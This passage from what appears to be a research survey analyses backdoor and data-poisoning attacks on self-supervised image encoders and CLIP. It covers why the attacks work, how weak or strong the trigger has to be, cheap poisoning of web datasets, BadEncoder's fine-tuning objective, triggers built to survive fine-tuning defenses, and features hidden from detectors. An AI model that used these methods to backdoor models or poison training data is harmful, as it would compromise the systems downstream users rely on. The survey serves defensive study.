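Dai and colleagues provide the most even comparison, testing six attacks at a 1% poisoning rate on the same four pretraining methods. On CIFAR-10, the patch attack had success rates between 13% and 39%. CTRL reached 97.9% with SimCLR and 93.2% with SimSiam, but about 66% with BYOL and chance level with MoCo v2. With all four methods, bi-level optimization stayed between 90.8% and 92.8%, and Noisy Alignment stayed above 88%.

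On ImageNet-100, the patch attack and CTRL mostly failed. Bi-level optimization's success rate fell by about ten percentage points, while Noisy Alignment reached about 85% with MoCo v2 and close to 100% with the other three pretraining methods. If Chen, Gui and colleagues are right about clean encoders, much of bi-level optimization's success on CIFAR-10 would have occurred without poisoning. Noisy Alignment therefore has the best evidence for a backdoor that works across datasets and pretraining methods, although its trigger is visible and it needs hundreds of images of the target class.

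## How backdoors learned without labels differ from supervised ones

In a supervised backdoor, the poisoned images share a patch and a label, and the network learns to predict the label from the patch. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, yet the features of triggered images still end up among those of the target class. Researchers have offered two explanations. Which one is right affects which pretraining methods are at risk and whether poisoned images stand out from clean ones.

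### Co-occurrence and alignment

Saha and colleagues attribute the effect of their patch attack to co-occurrence: the patch is easy to match across views and appears only on Rottweilers, so the encoder learns it as a feature of Rottweilers. At test time, the encoder's response to the patch outweighs its response to the rest of the image.

One experiment suggests that the patch has to be confined to one class. When the patch was pasted on 5% of ImageNet-100 images, chosen at random from all classes, accuracy on patched test images was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder. The targeted attack on MoCo v2 lowered accuracy by about as much with a tenth as many patched images.

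Wang and colleagues express a similar idea in terms of information. Poisoning adds a new yes-or-no feature *S* to the dataset, and the encoder should learn *S* most easily if it is closely related to what the encoder is already learning. They propose choosing the poisoned images to maximize the mutual information between the images *X* and *S*, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Taken literally, this criterion can't distinguish one choice of images from another. The image fully determines whether it carries the trigger, so the mutual information equals the entropy of *S*, which depends only on how many images the attacker poisons. The preference for images of one class comes from the feature similarity score they use as a practical substitute.

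In their paper on CTRL, the attack with a faint color ripple, Li and colleagues give a more specific account based on alignment, the pulling together of two views. They assume that the features of a triggered image are a mixture of the features of the clean image *x* and those of the trigger *r*:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r).$$

If both views keep the trigger, the product of their features, which training tries to increase, has three parts:

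$$(1-\alpha)^2 D + \alpha^2 R + \alpha(1-\alpha) M,$$

where, with a plus sign marking the second view,

$$D = f(x)^\top f(x^+), \quad R = f(r)^\top f(r^+), \quad M = f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+).$$

*D* matches the dog in one view with the dog in the other, and *R* matches the trigger with itself. *M* matches the trigger with the dog, so increasing it moves the trigger's features toward those of the target class. Its weight, α(1 − α), is 0.25 when the trigger and the dog contribute equally but only 0.09 when either contributes 90%. This suggests that a trigger can be too strong, whereas under the co-occurrence account a more conspicuous patch should only be easier to detect.

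Zhou and colleagues still gave the alignment account in 2026, writing that a trigger that persists across views can become a stable cue to an image's meaning.

### When only one view shows the trigger

Both accounts assume that the trigger patch appears in both views. The backdoor might instead come from pairs in which cropping has removed the patch from one view. Matching a dog with the patch to the same dog without it might teach the encoder to associate the patch with dogs.

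Saha and colleagues tested this by giving MoCo v2 one patched view and one clean view of each poisoned image, choosing at random which view was patched. The downstream classifier then wrongly assigned an average of 52 patched images to the target class, compared with 461 in the normal attack and 23 for a clean encoder. They also tried to teach the encoder to recognize the patch by adding it to both views of random images from all classes. The count was 47, so this did not help the attack.

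This is probably because the encoder can match such a pair by ignoring the patch. Suppose two crops of a dog have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the patch's features are initially unrelated to the dog's. If the encoder gives the patch and the dog equal weight, the similarity rises to 0.8 when both views contain the patch but falls to 0.42 when only one does. Training therefore favors representing a patch that both views share and ignoring a patch that appears in only one, just as the encoder learns to ignore color distortions.

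CorruptEncoder works best when one crop shows the trigger and the other shows the target object, which seems to contradict this result. However, its two views have less in common than those in Saha and colleagues' control, where both showed the dog. In CorruptEncoder's ideal pair, one crop shows only part of a dog, and the other shows the trigger on an unrelated background. The encoder has little else to match, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to move the features of the trigger and the dog together.

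Zhang, Liu and colleagues provide evidence for this with localized cropping, their defense that takes the second crop from a slightly enlarged version of the first crop's region. The more they enlarged the region, the more often the two crops could show different things:

| Enlargement of the first crop's region | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 56.3% |
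| 30% | 17.1% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 61.0% |
| Ordinary random crops | 89.9% | 61.2% |

Cropping matters far more to the attack than the other augmentations. The attack success rate was still 69.3% with random crops alone, but 2% with all the other augmentations and no random crops.

Chen, Gui and colleagues, who developed Noisy Alignment in 2025, ran a more direct test. They gave the encoder pairs of separate images, a clean image of the target class and a triggered image of another class. An attacker who can only plant data couldn't do this, but the test isolates the mechanism because the trigger is never in both views. On ImageNet-100, the attack success rate was between 96.1% and 98.5% with four pretraining methods, compared with between 33.9% and 70.2% for the ordinary patch attack.

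The trigger has to be useful for matching views, and the target class has to be involved in the match. The trigger does not have to be in both views, although Saha and colleagues' explanation implied that it did.

### Pretraining without matching views

If matching views creates the backdoor, pretraining tasks that don't match views should be safer. Saha and colleagues tried the patch attack on two older methods, Jigsaw and RotNet. Jigsaw shuffles the tiles of an image and trains the network to work out their arrangement, while RotNet trains it to recognize how far an image has been rotated. The table shows how many patched images the downstream classifiers, trained on 1% of the labels, wrongly assigned to the target class, averaged over ten pairs of class and patch.

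| Method | Clean accuracy of the poisoned model | Count, clean model | Count, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 60.1% | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 49 | 63 |

The attack had little effect on Jigsaw and RotNet, but they also produced poor classifiers, and a backdoor depends on a classifier that can recognize the target class. Low accuracy is probably only part of the explanation. With 10% of the labels, RotNet's accuracy rose to 40.6%, not far below MoCo v2's in the table, but its count was 32, slightly lower than a clean RotNet model's.

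RotNet still learned something from the patch. In the test with 10% of the labels, accuracy on patched images was 34.6% for the clean model and 26.6% for the poisoned one. The patch may have been useful for RotNet's own task, since a pattern with a fixed orientation shows how far the image has been rotated. The patch would then be a strong feature without being linked to Rottweilers.

#### Masked images

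Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, are a more important case because they produce much better features than Jigsaw or RotNet. In Saha and colleagues' test, the count rose only from 13 to 82, or 1.7% of the patched images from other classes. But they fine-tuned the whole model on the labeled data instead of freezing the encoder, so they could not tell whether pretraining had failed to create a backdoor or fine-tuning had removed it. Backdoors can survive fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a whole SimCLR model poisoned with CTRL, the attack succeeded 71.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% when they trained only the classifier.

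In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) tested masked models without fine-tuning the encoder. They pretrained the encoder on 20 ImageNet classes, then trained classifiers on its features for other datasets. A single patch had little effect on a masked autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, the classifier assigned 53% of the patched images to the target class, compared with 50% for a clean encoder. On STL-10, which has larger images, the figures were 29% and 15%. Fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the weak result in Saha and colleagues' test.

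When Shen and colleagues pasted nine copies of the patch on each poisoned image, the success rate rose to 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on STL-10. The STL-10 result is more convincing because, even with a clean encoder, the classifier assigned 57% of the nine-patch images to the target class on CIFAR-10, compared with 17.5% on STL-10.

They suggest that a single patch fails because masking hides it, but masking alone would rarely hide the whole patch. The model divides the image into 16×16-pixel tiles and hides 75% of them. A 50×50-pixel patch touches at least 16 tiles, so the chance of hiding them all is about 1% or less. Partial hiding may still be enough to weaken the attack. Extra copies of the patch could also help because the model can use a visible copy to reconstruct a hidden one, so learning to represent the pattern would reduce its reconstruction error.

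The success with nine copies shows that a backdoor can form even when the model isn't trained to match views. It may form because a visible trigger helps the model predict that the hidden tiles contain an airplane, the target class. This would be co-occurrence in a broader sense than Saha and colleagues intended.

However, the evidence is narrow. The attack altered 4.5% of the pretraining set, or 90% of the target class, although altering 1.5% of the set was enough for a success rate of 95.8% on STL-10. Success also depended on the pattern. On STL-10, two colored patterns had success rates of about 98%, a third had 63%, and a plain white square had 7%. On CIFAR-10, the third pattern had a success rate of 0%, compared with 58% on a clean encoder. Shen and colleagues do not explain these differences.

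The attack was also much weaker on CAE, a masked model that learns to predict coded descriptions of the hidden tiles. With nine patches, the success rate was 52% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on STL-10, compared with 35% and 13% for clean encoders. The newer Noisy Alignment experiments don't show how vulnerable masked models are, because they cover models trained on images with text and image-only methods that match views.

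### Learning speed and mixed features

In 2023, Li and colleagues, who developed CTRL, directly compared supervised and contrastive backdoors. They used the same kinds of trigger in both settings and poisoned 1% of the training images, in most tests from the target class only. They trained small, standard ResNet-18 networks either with labels or with SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo, and chose the length of training so that clean accuracy would be similar.

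The early drop in the loss on poisoned images, which Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on, appeared only in the supervised attacks. In the contrastive attacks, the losses on poisoned and clean images fell gradually and at nearly the same pace on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, although the loss on poisoned images was slightly lower on the two datasets with 100 classes. According to Li and colleagues, this is because a supervised network can learn just the trigger from poisoned images, which is easy, and learn what the class looks like from clean images, while a contrastive encoder learns both the trigger and the class from the same poisoned images.

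In supervised attacks, the features of poisoned images formed a cluster separate from those of clean images in the target class, even though both had the same label. In contrastive attacks, the two groups overlapped. The supervised clusters can stay apart because the label loss only requires them to fall on the same side of the classifier's boundaries.

To measure this overlap, Li and colleagues defined the entanglement ratio. They collected a reference set with equal numbers of images from each class and treated the poisoned images as an extra class. They then took *m* other clean images of the target class and found the *k* nearest neighbors of each in the reference set, by distance between features. If *n*ᶜ(*x*) is the number of those neighbors that belong to class *c*, the ratio is

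$$\mathrm{ER}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{n_c(x_i)}{k}.$$

For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbors of clean target-class images were poisoned images, and about the same share were clean images from the target class. If neighbors were spread evenly over the 101 groups, each group's share would be about 1%. In the supervised attacks, the poisoned images had no higher share than an ordinary non-target class.

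The exact value may not be reliable. Li and colleagues report using 800 reference images per class and 1,000 test images of the target class, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, so the samples there must have been smaller or contained repeats. A high ratio alone also doesn't prove that the encoder has linked the trigger to the class, because poisoned training images are mostly pictures of the target class, and an encoder that ignored the trigger would still place them near that class.

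In the earlier CTRL paper, Li and colleagues measured the attack's effect more directly. They added the trigger to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from all classes, found each image's 100 nearest neighbors among clean images, and calculated what share of those neighbors belonged to the target class. At the best trigger strength, the share was close to 100%. The encoder placed triggered images of frogs and ships near the target class, which it would not have done if it had ignored the trigger.

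In a poisoned SimCLR encoder, the features that identify the class and those that respond to the trigger build up gradually through the same layers. Li and colleagues cut the encoder off at different depths and trained a classifier on the features at each point. From the earliest cut to the full encoder, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and the attack success rate from 15.2% to 86.4%. By contrast, the *BadNets* road-sign network had distinct groups of neurons for the trigger.

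Triggered images can lie near the target class and still be distinguishable from it. Li and colleagues also found that triggered images lay closer to one another than the images of any clean class did, a property that some detectors use. *DSBA* (2026), which proposes a harder-to-detect attack, describes existing attacks on encoders as leaving pronounced signals that distinguish poisoned features from normal data.

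### Why a stronger trigger can fail

The sharpest difference between the two kinds of backdoor appears when the attacker makes the trigger stronger. In a supervised attack, a larger patch or a stronger ripple quickly raises the attack success rate to about 100%, where it stays. In a contrastive attack, the rate rises and then collapses. Li and colleagues varied the width of a square patch on the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-10:

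| Width of the patch | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

For a backdoor to work in self-supervised pretraining, the encoder must link poisoned images to other triggered images through the trigger, and to clean images of the target class through their ordinary content. If the trigger is too weak, the encoder doesn't group triggered images of other classes with the poisoned ones. If it is too strong, the encoder can match views of poisoned images by the trigger alone, and their features retain little information about the pictured object. The triggered images then form a cluster away from the target class. The downstream classifier trains only on clean labeled images, so it doesn't learn to assign that cluster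 to the target class. In supervised training, the poisoned images carry the target label, so the classifier can learn to give the cluster that label even if it is far from the clean target images.

The very low success rates fit this explanation. A trigger with no effect should succeed about 10% of the time, as the one-pixel patch did. A rate of 0.1% means the classifier assigns almost all triggered images to classes other than the target.

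Li and colleagues checked the explanation by estimating how much information about the clean image remained in the features of its triggered version. In supervised attacks, this information quickly fell to its minimum as the trigger became stronger, while the attack kept working. In contrastive attacks, it fell more gradually, and the attack succeeded most often while some of it remained.

The CTRL paper also gives a theoretical argument. Under idealized assumptions about the encoder, Li and colleagues prove that the average similarity between a triggered image and the target class is at least

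$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)},$$

where α is again the trigger's share of the features and ε is a small number. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.04 at α = 0.1, rises to 0.55 at α = 0.8, and drops to −0.05 at α = 0.95. They conclude that the similarity itself rises and then falls. A lower bound can't establish that, because the true similarity may stay high while the guarantee weakens. Their measurements are better evidence. As they strengthened the ripple, the share of target-class neighbors rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back toward 0. The attack success rate followed the same course with a delay, probably because features can drift some way from the class before they cross the classifier's boundary.

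In these experiments, the trigger had the same strength in training and testing. Strengthening it only at test time has a different effect because the encoder has already learned where to map it. In the CTRL tests, a stronger ripple at test time raised the success rate. An attacker therefore has to choose a moderate trigger for the training data without knowing the victim's pretraining method. On CIFAR-10, a ten-pixel patch would have been among the best choices against BYOL and MoCo but useless against SimCLR.

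Masked autoencoders may not have the same limit. Shen and colleagues' nine patches cover about 45% of an image if they don't overlap, which is more than the 20-pixel patch that failed with all three contrastive methods covered. The attack's success rate rose as the patches grew. The datasets and patterns differ too much for a firm comparison, and Li and colleagues left masked autoencoders to future work.

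Most of Li and colleagues' other tests also used ResNet-18. They found similar loss curves and mixed features with ResNet-50 and two compact designs, but only for SimCLR on CIFAR-10. They did not test composite images like those in CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment, which put the trigger and the target object in separate areas. The limit on trigger strength may be looser for these attacks because a strong trigger doesn't compete with the object within one crop.

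## Poisoning image and text pairs

Captions give the attacker much of the control that labels would. The attacker can put the trigger on any image and pair it with a caption that names the target class, such as "a photo of a banana". Training then pulls the features of the triggered image toward those of the caption, much as a poisoned-label attack pulls the image toward a false label.

The caption is especially useful to an attacker because many people use CLIP for zero-shot classification, which doesn't require training a downstream classifier. They write a short description of each class, and the model picks the description whose features are most similar to the image's. A class description can be almost the same as the captions in the poisoned pairs.

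### Three hundred pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study such attacks. They used Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. They pasted a 16×16 pixel checkerboard patch, about 0.5% of the image area, on a small number of images and replaced their captions with others from the dataset that contained the name of the target class. Some captions found this way fit the class less well, such as one for "basketball" about a hoop on a rural house, but most are good enough.

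A caption still gives an attacker less control over the image encoder than a fixed label does, because CLIP also trains a text encoder and can match a false pair by moving the features of either the image or the caption. If all the poisoned images had the same caption, training might move only that caption's features and leave the image encoder unharmed. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, since moving the features of the triggered images toward all the captions is easier than moving every caption's features toward the images.

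Poisoning 300 pairs, or 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, gave an attack success rate of about 50% in zero-shot classification without significantly reducing clean accuracy. Saha and colleagues' patch attack on images alone used a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is fifty times higher and would mean 15,000 pairs in Conceptual Captions. In their test on the full ImageNet, which is closer in size to Conceptual Captions, about 1,300 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 2%.

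In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) got much higher success rates on the same dataset, 98.1% with 300 pairs and 95.3% with 75. They used captions such as "a photo of a banana", which resemble the descriptions used in zero-shot classification, whereas Carlini and Terzis used only captions they found in the data. They also trained for 64 passes through the data instead of 30, with much smaller batches. Either the captions or the training settings could explain the gap, and neither paper isolates the cause.

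Bansal and colleagues also tried the equivalent of a clean-label attack. They put the patch on 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas and left the captions unchanged. The attack succeeded 83.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% when they gave the same number of images false captions. Checking that captions match their images would therefore not stop every attack.

Larger datasets and models offer little protection. To save computation, Carlini and Terzis measured how similar the features of triggered images were to one another. With 300 poisoned pairs, this similarity hardly changed as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, it declined once the dataset passed 1 million pairs. They could not backdoor a model with 1 million parameters, but the attack worked consistently on one with 30 million.

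### Removing the backdoor by fine-tuning

Bansal and colleagues base their defense, CleanCLIP, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on the trigger and the target caption appearing together. Training the encoders on images and text separately should weaken this link. The defender fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs with two losses. One is the usual CLIP loss, which matches images with captions, and the other matches each image with an augmented version of itself and each caption with a reworded version.

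On a model poisoned with 1,500 patched images, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 10.5% and clean ImageNet accuracy from 19.1% to 18.1%. Accuracy was already low before fine-tuning because 3 million pairs is a small training set for CLIP. Fine-tuning needed both loss functions. The CLIP loss alone left the success rate at 99.8%, while the second loss alone cut it to 0.9% but also reduced clean accuracy to 13.1%.

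CleanCLIP had the intended effect on the features, making those of an image and its triggered version more similar. In a model poisoned with a faint pattern over the whole image, their average cosine similarity was about 0.19 before CleanCLIP and about 0.7 after, close to the 0.8 of a model that had never been poisoned.

CleanCLIP is less effective with less clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch attack still succeeded 53% of the time. Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's released CLIP model by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. CleanCLIP cut the attack's success rate on this model from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

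A user with labeled images has a stronger option. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on 50,000 labeled ImageNet images, the patch attack's success rate fell to zero. But this fine-tuning turns a general model into a classifier for one set of classes.

### Triggers that survive fine-tuning

An ordinary patch has no connection to bananas, so poisoning must change the encoder substantially to create one, and clean fine-tuning can undo the change. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) optimizes the patch against the original CLIP model before poisoning, so that images carrying it already have features close to those of banana captions and real banana photographs. Poisoning then needs to change the model only slightly, and clean fine-tuning does little to reverse the change because real bananas in the clean data reinforce the region of feature space where the triggered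 images lie.

Fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 image and text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, gave an attack success rate of 98.8%. The rate was still 89.6% after the CleanCLIP defense. It fell to 74.5% after CleanCLIP when the patch was optimized only toward the captions, and to 65.2% when it was optimized only toward the photographs, so both parts of the optimization contribute.

These figures may overstate how well the backdoor survives. A patch optimized to look like a banana to the original CLIP might fool even an unpoisoned model, as Chen, Gui and colleagues found for optimized triggers on image encoders. The results table doesn't include a success rate for the clean model. If the patch does fool that model, part of the attack's remaining success after fine-tuning comes from an ordinary weakness of CLIP.

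Another attack with the same name, *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023), leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and puts the backdoor in learned prompts. The user gets a small network that generates the context for each class name from the image, replacing a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a". The attacker trains this network together with a faint noise trigger. When present, the trigger changes both the image's features and the text features that represent the classes.

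The attack needed only 16 labeled images per class and had an average success rate of 99.5%, or 99.0% for classes absent from the attacker's data. With prompts that did not depend on the image, the success rate for those absent classes was 2.2%. Bai and colleagues show that the attack evades Neural Cleanse and that pruning removes it only by greatly reducing clean accuracy. Their main experiments do not cover later fine-tuning. CleanCLIP would be poorly suited to this attack because it repairs the encoders, while the backdoor is in the prompt network. Discarding that network and writing prompts by hand should remove the backdoor.

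To counter the attack by Liang, Zhu and colleagues, *CleanerCLIP* (2024) added altered captions to the fine-tuning data. This defense worked against that attack but not against *BadCLIP++* (2026), which Liang, Jing and colleagues designed to be harder to remove by fine-tuning. They optimize a trigger that resembles a small QR code so that all triggered images cluster tightly near the center of the real banana images. They also insert a phrase about bananas into each original caption instead of replacing it, which makes the false pairs less conspicuous.

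They support the design with a bound on how one step of clean fine-tuning changes the loss on triggered images. Let *g*ᵦ be the gradient of that loss, *g*_c the gradient of the loss on clean data, η the step size and κ a limit on the curvature. Then

$$\Delta L_b \le -\eta\, g_b^\top g_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta^2\lVert g_c\rVert^2.$$

Suppose both gradients have length 1, their product is 0.5 and κ is 10. A step of 0.01 changes the backdoor loss by at most −0.005 + 0.0005, so clean training actually strengthens the backdoor. With a step of 0.2, the bound is −0.1 + 0.2, which no longer rules out forgetting. Liang, Jing and colleagues prove that the product cannot be negative if the triggered cluster is close enough to the target class. The proof covers small steps near the poisoned model, not a whole fine-tuning run, so the experiments carry more weight. These are their attack success rates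 for OpenAI's CLIP:

| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
| BadCLIP (Liang, Zhu and colleagues) | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% |

Each of these defenses lowered clean accuracy from about 59% to between 53% and 54.5%. Most of this loss came from the fine-tuning, which also lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned CLIP from 59.7% to about 55–56%.

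*InverTune* (2025) describes another fine-tuning defense, in which the defender estimates the likely target class, reconstructs the trigger, and then tunes the model to stop responding to it. InverTune was not among the nineteen defenses that Liang, Jing and colleagues tested, so their results do not show whether it can remove BadCLIP++.

### Protecting the pretraining run

Someone who trains CLIP from scratch can try to keep the model from learning the backdoor, but this is difficult because CLIP learns false pairs quickly. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) report in *Better Safe than Sorry* that, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, false pairs become indistinguishable from clean ones after a single pass through the data. When Bansal and colleagues added CleanCLIP's second loss during pretraining, the three attacks with false captions still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

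*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), by the same three researchers, introduced RoCLIP. The method assumes that early in training a poisoned image is still far from captions of the target class. At regular intervals, it replaces each image's own caption with the caption most similar to the image in a large, changing pool. A patched photograph of a deer with a caption about trucks will then usually be paired with a caption about deer or an unrelated one. Clean images mostly get captions similar to their own.

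This defense reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks to as low as 0%, with zero-shot accuracy similar to ordinary CLIP's. Defending against stronger attacks requires more frequent matching with the pool, which lowers accuracy on some tasks. The later paper describes the possible drop in accuracy as significant.

That paper's own method, SafeCLIP, is designed to avoid the loss by treating only suspicious pairs differently. It assumes that a false pair has low image-caption similarity if the model first learns about images and text separately. Training starts with about five passes of this separate learning, followed by one pass with the CLIP loss at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. A statistical model then divides the pairs into a safe group with high similarity and a risky group. The CLIP loss applies only to the safe group, which grows as training continues, while the model still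 learns from the risky images and captions separately. SafeCLIP reduced backdoor success rates from as high as 100% to 0%, without a reported loss of accuracy, at poisoning rates of up to 0.15%.

A banana image with a trigger patch and a truthful caption should pass SafeCLIP's similarity test, but the attack may still fail. In Bansal and colleagues' pretraining test, applying the extra loss to images and captions separately cut the success rate of the truthful-caption attack from 83.6% to 0.01%, though it did little against attacks with false captions.

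BadCLIP++ is the most serious challenge to RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. The abstract gives a success rate above 99.90% under all nineteen defenses, including these two. This can't be exactly right, since the paper reports 96.3% against CleanerCLIP. The main experiments also start from a pretrained CLIP model, while RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are meant for training from scratch. An optimized trigger has an advantage against a pretrained model because the model already has the features that the trigger exploits.

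### Planting pairs in web data

Carlini and Terzis point out that anyone who can post images online could attempt their attack, because nobody reviews these datasets by hand. An attacker who publishes a page before the data is collected can choose both the image and its caption. In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined a method that works on datasets that already exist, in which the attacker buys expired domains but cannot change the captions.

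A domain buyer cannot change the captions, but could put triggered images at addresses whose captions already name the target class, such as banana. Carlini and Terzis also took their captions from the dataset. For $60, a buyer could have controlled about 40,000 LAION-400M images, but only 40 would be useful if one caption in a thousand names the target class. A common target class, or domains chosen for their captions, would raise the number.

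It is unknown whether a few hundred pairs would be enough in a dataset of that size. Carlini and Terzis tested backdoors on at most 3 million pairs. The experiments on OpenAI's CLIP add the poison during fine-tuning, in 1,500 of 500,000 pairs (0.3%), which is thirty times the rate in the original attack. This setup better represents someone who fine-tunes on a small contaminated dataset, or who releases a poisoned model, than someone who plants images on the web. Integrity checks can block replaced images, but not pairs that were already poisoned when the dataset was first collected. For those, the defender has to protect the training run or find the pairs beforehand, for example by their unusual neighborhoods in feature space.

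## Altering the weights of a pretrained encoder

An attacker with a clean encoder can retrain it to map triggered images to the features of the target class, then publish the result. This attacker does not have to poison data and hope that training produces a backdoor. The attacker may be the company that trained the encoder, or an outsider who downloads it and uploads an altered copy to a site such as GitHub.

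### BadEncoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, introduced the method that later attacks build on. The attacker starts with a clean encoder *f*, a set of unlabeled images, and at least one reference image of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. The attacker then fine-tunes a copy of the encoder, *f*′, to minimize

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2,$$

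where

$$L_0 = -\mathbb{E}\big[s(f'(T(x)), f'(x_r))\big], \quad L_1 = -\mathbb{E}\big[s(f'(x_r), f(x_r))\big], \quad L_2 = -\mathbb{E}\big[s(f'(x), f(x))\big].$$

Here *x* is an unlabeled image, *T*(*x*) is the same image with the trigger, *x*ᵣ is a reference image, and *s* is cosine similarity. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are normally 1.

The first term, *L*₀, gives every triggered image the features of the truck. Alone, it would also let the encoder move the truck's features toward those of the triggered images, out of the region that a downstream classifier labels as trucks. *L*₁ prevents this by keeping the truck's features close to their original values, and *L*₂ does the same for ordinary images. The two encoders are identical when fine-tuning begins, so *L*₁ and *L*₂ are already close to their minimum of −1. Only *L*₀ can fall much further, so most of the change is in how the encoder responds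 to the trigger.

Jia and colleagues tested each term of the objective on a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, with a downstream classifier trained on STL-10 and a white 10×10 square as the trigger. The full objective gave an attack success rate of 99.7%. Without *L*₀ the rate was 9.5%, about chance, and without *L*₁ it was 59.2%. Removing *L*₂ cut clean accuracy from 76% to 50%, as expected, but it also cut the success rate to 9.1%, because the classifier built on the damaged features no longer recognized the reference truck as a truck.

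They also altered two public encoders. Google had pretrained the first on ImageNet. Using 1% of the ImageNet training images and a 50×50 square, they reached success rates between 98.9% and 99.99% on traffic signs, house numbers and STL-10, with no loss of clean accuracy. The second was OpenAI's CLIP. They did not have its training data, so they fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 images. The success rate was at least 99.3% with trained classifiers and at least 99.8% in zero-shot classification.

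The zero-shot result is most informative on STL-10, where the altered model was 92.8% accurate on clean images, down from 94.6% before the alteration. On images of house numbers, the unaltered CLIP was only 12% accurate and already assigned 54% of the triggered images to the target class. All the rates for triggered images include images that actually belong to the target class.

The unlabeled images can be very different from the pretraining data. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of food to alter the CIFAR-10 encoder, the attack's success rate was 98.2% on STL-10, 93.3% on traffic signs and 84.8% on house numbers.

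### Why downstream classifiers inherit the backdoor

The backdoor passes to downstream classifiers in the same way as one from poisoned data. The encoder maps triggered images to the region of feature space that a classifier trained on clean data labels "truck".

For a linear classifier, a short calculation shows how close the features have to be. Let *m* be the margin by which the reference image's score for "truck" exceeds its score for some other class *j*, and let *w*ₜ and *w*ⱼ be the classifier's weights for the two classes. If *z* is the feature vector of a triggered image and *z*ᵣ that of the reference image, the margin for the triggered image lies between

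$$m - \lVert w_t - w_j\rVert\,\lVert z - z_r\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad m + \lVert w_t - w_j\rVert\,\lVert z - z_r\rVert.$$

Suppose the feature vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or 0.14. If the weights differ by 5, the margin can change by at most 0.71. If the reference image has a margin of 1, the classifier therefore assigns every such triggered image to the target class. If the classifier gets the reference image wrong, with a margin of −1, it also places the triggered images outside the target class, and the attack fails almost completely.

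Jia and colleagues saw this all-or-nothing behavior when they tried three truck photographs one at a time. The success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, because the downstream classifier recognized only the first photograph as a truck. Using all three gave 99.2%, so an attacker can guard against a bad choice by using several reference photographs.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, may have run into the same problem with face encoders. They fine-tuned one encoder with the same three kinds of loss term. The attack succeeded on about 99% of triggered images when the downstream task was classifying race or age, but on none when it was classifying emotions. They do not explain this failure, but it would occur if the emotion classifier misclassified the reference images.

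The attacker also loses control over the predicted class if the user's task does not include the target class. The classifier then assigns triggered images to the nearest available class, as happened with Li and colleagues' poisoned encoders, so the attacker can still cause errors.

To attack several tasks, the attacker can plant several backdoors, each with its own trigger and reference image. When Jia and colleagues attacked three tasks at once, their success rates were 93.4% on traffic signs and 100% on both house numbers and STL-10.

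### Moving triggered features in among the clean ones

BadEncoder pulls all triggered images toward the same few reference points, so their features are very similar to each other and far from those of clean images. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between two triggered images, compared with 0.27 between two clean ones. The distance between the triggered and clean sets of features was 0.107, about 14 times the distance between two random sets of clean images. Detectors for released encoders rely on one or the other of these signs.

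Tao and colleagues argue that the backdoor can work without either sign. Their attack, DRUPE, adds terms that move the triggered features into the clean distribution and spread them out. It measures the gap between the triggered and clean features with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets onto random lines and compares them along each line.

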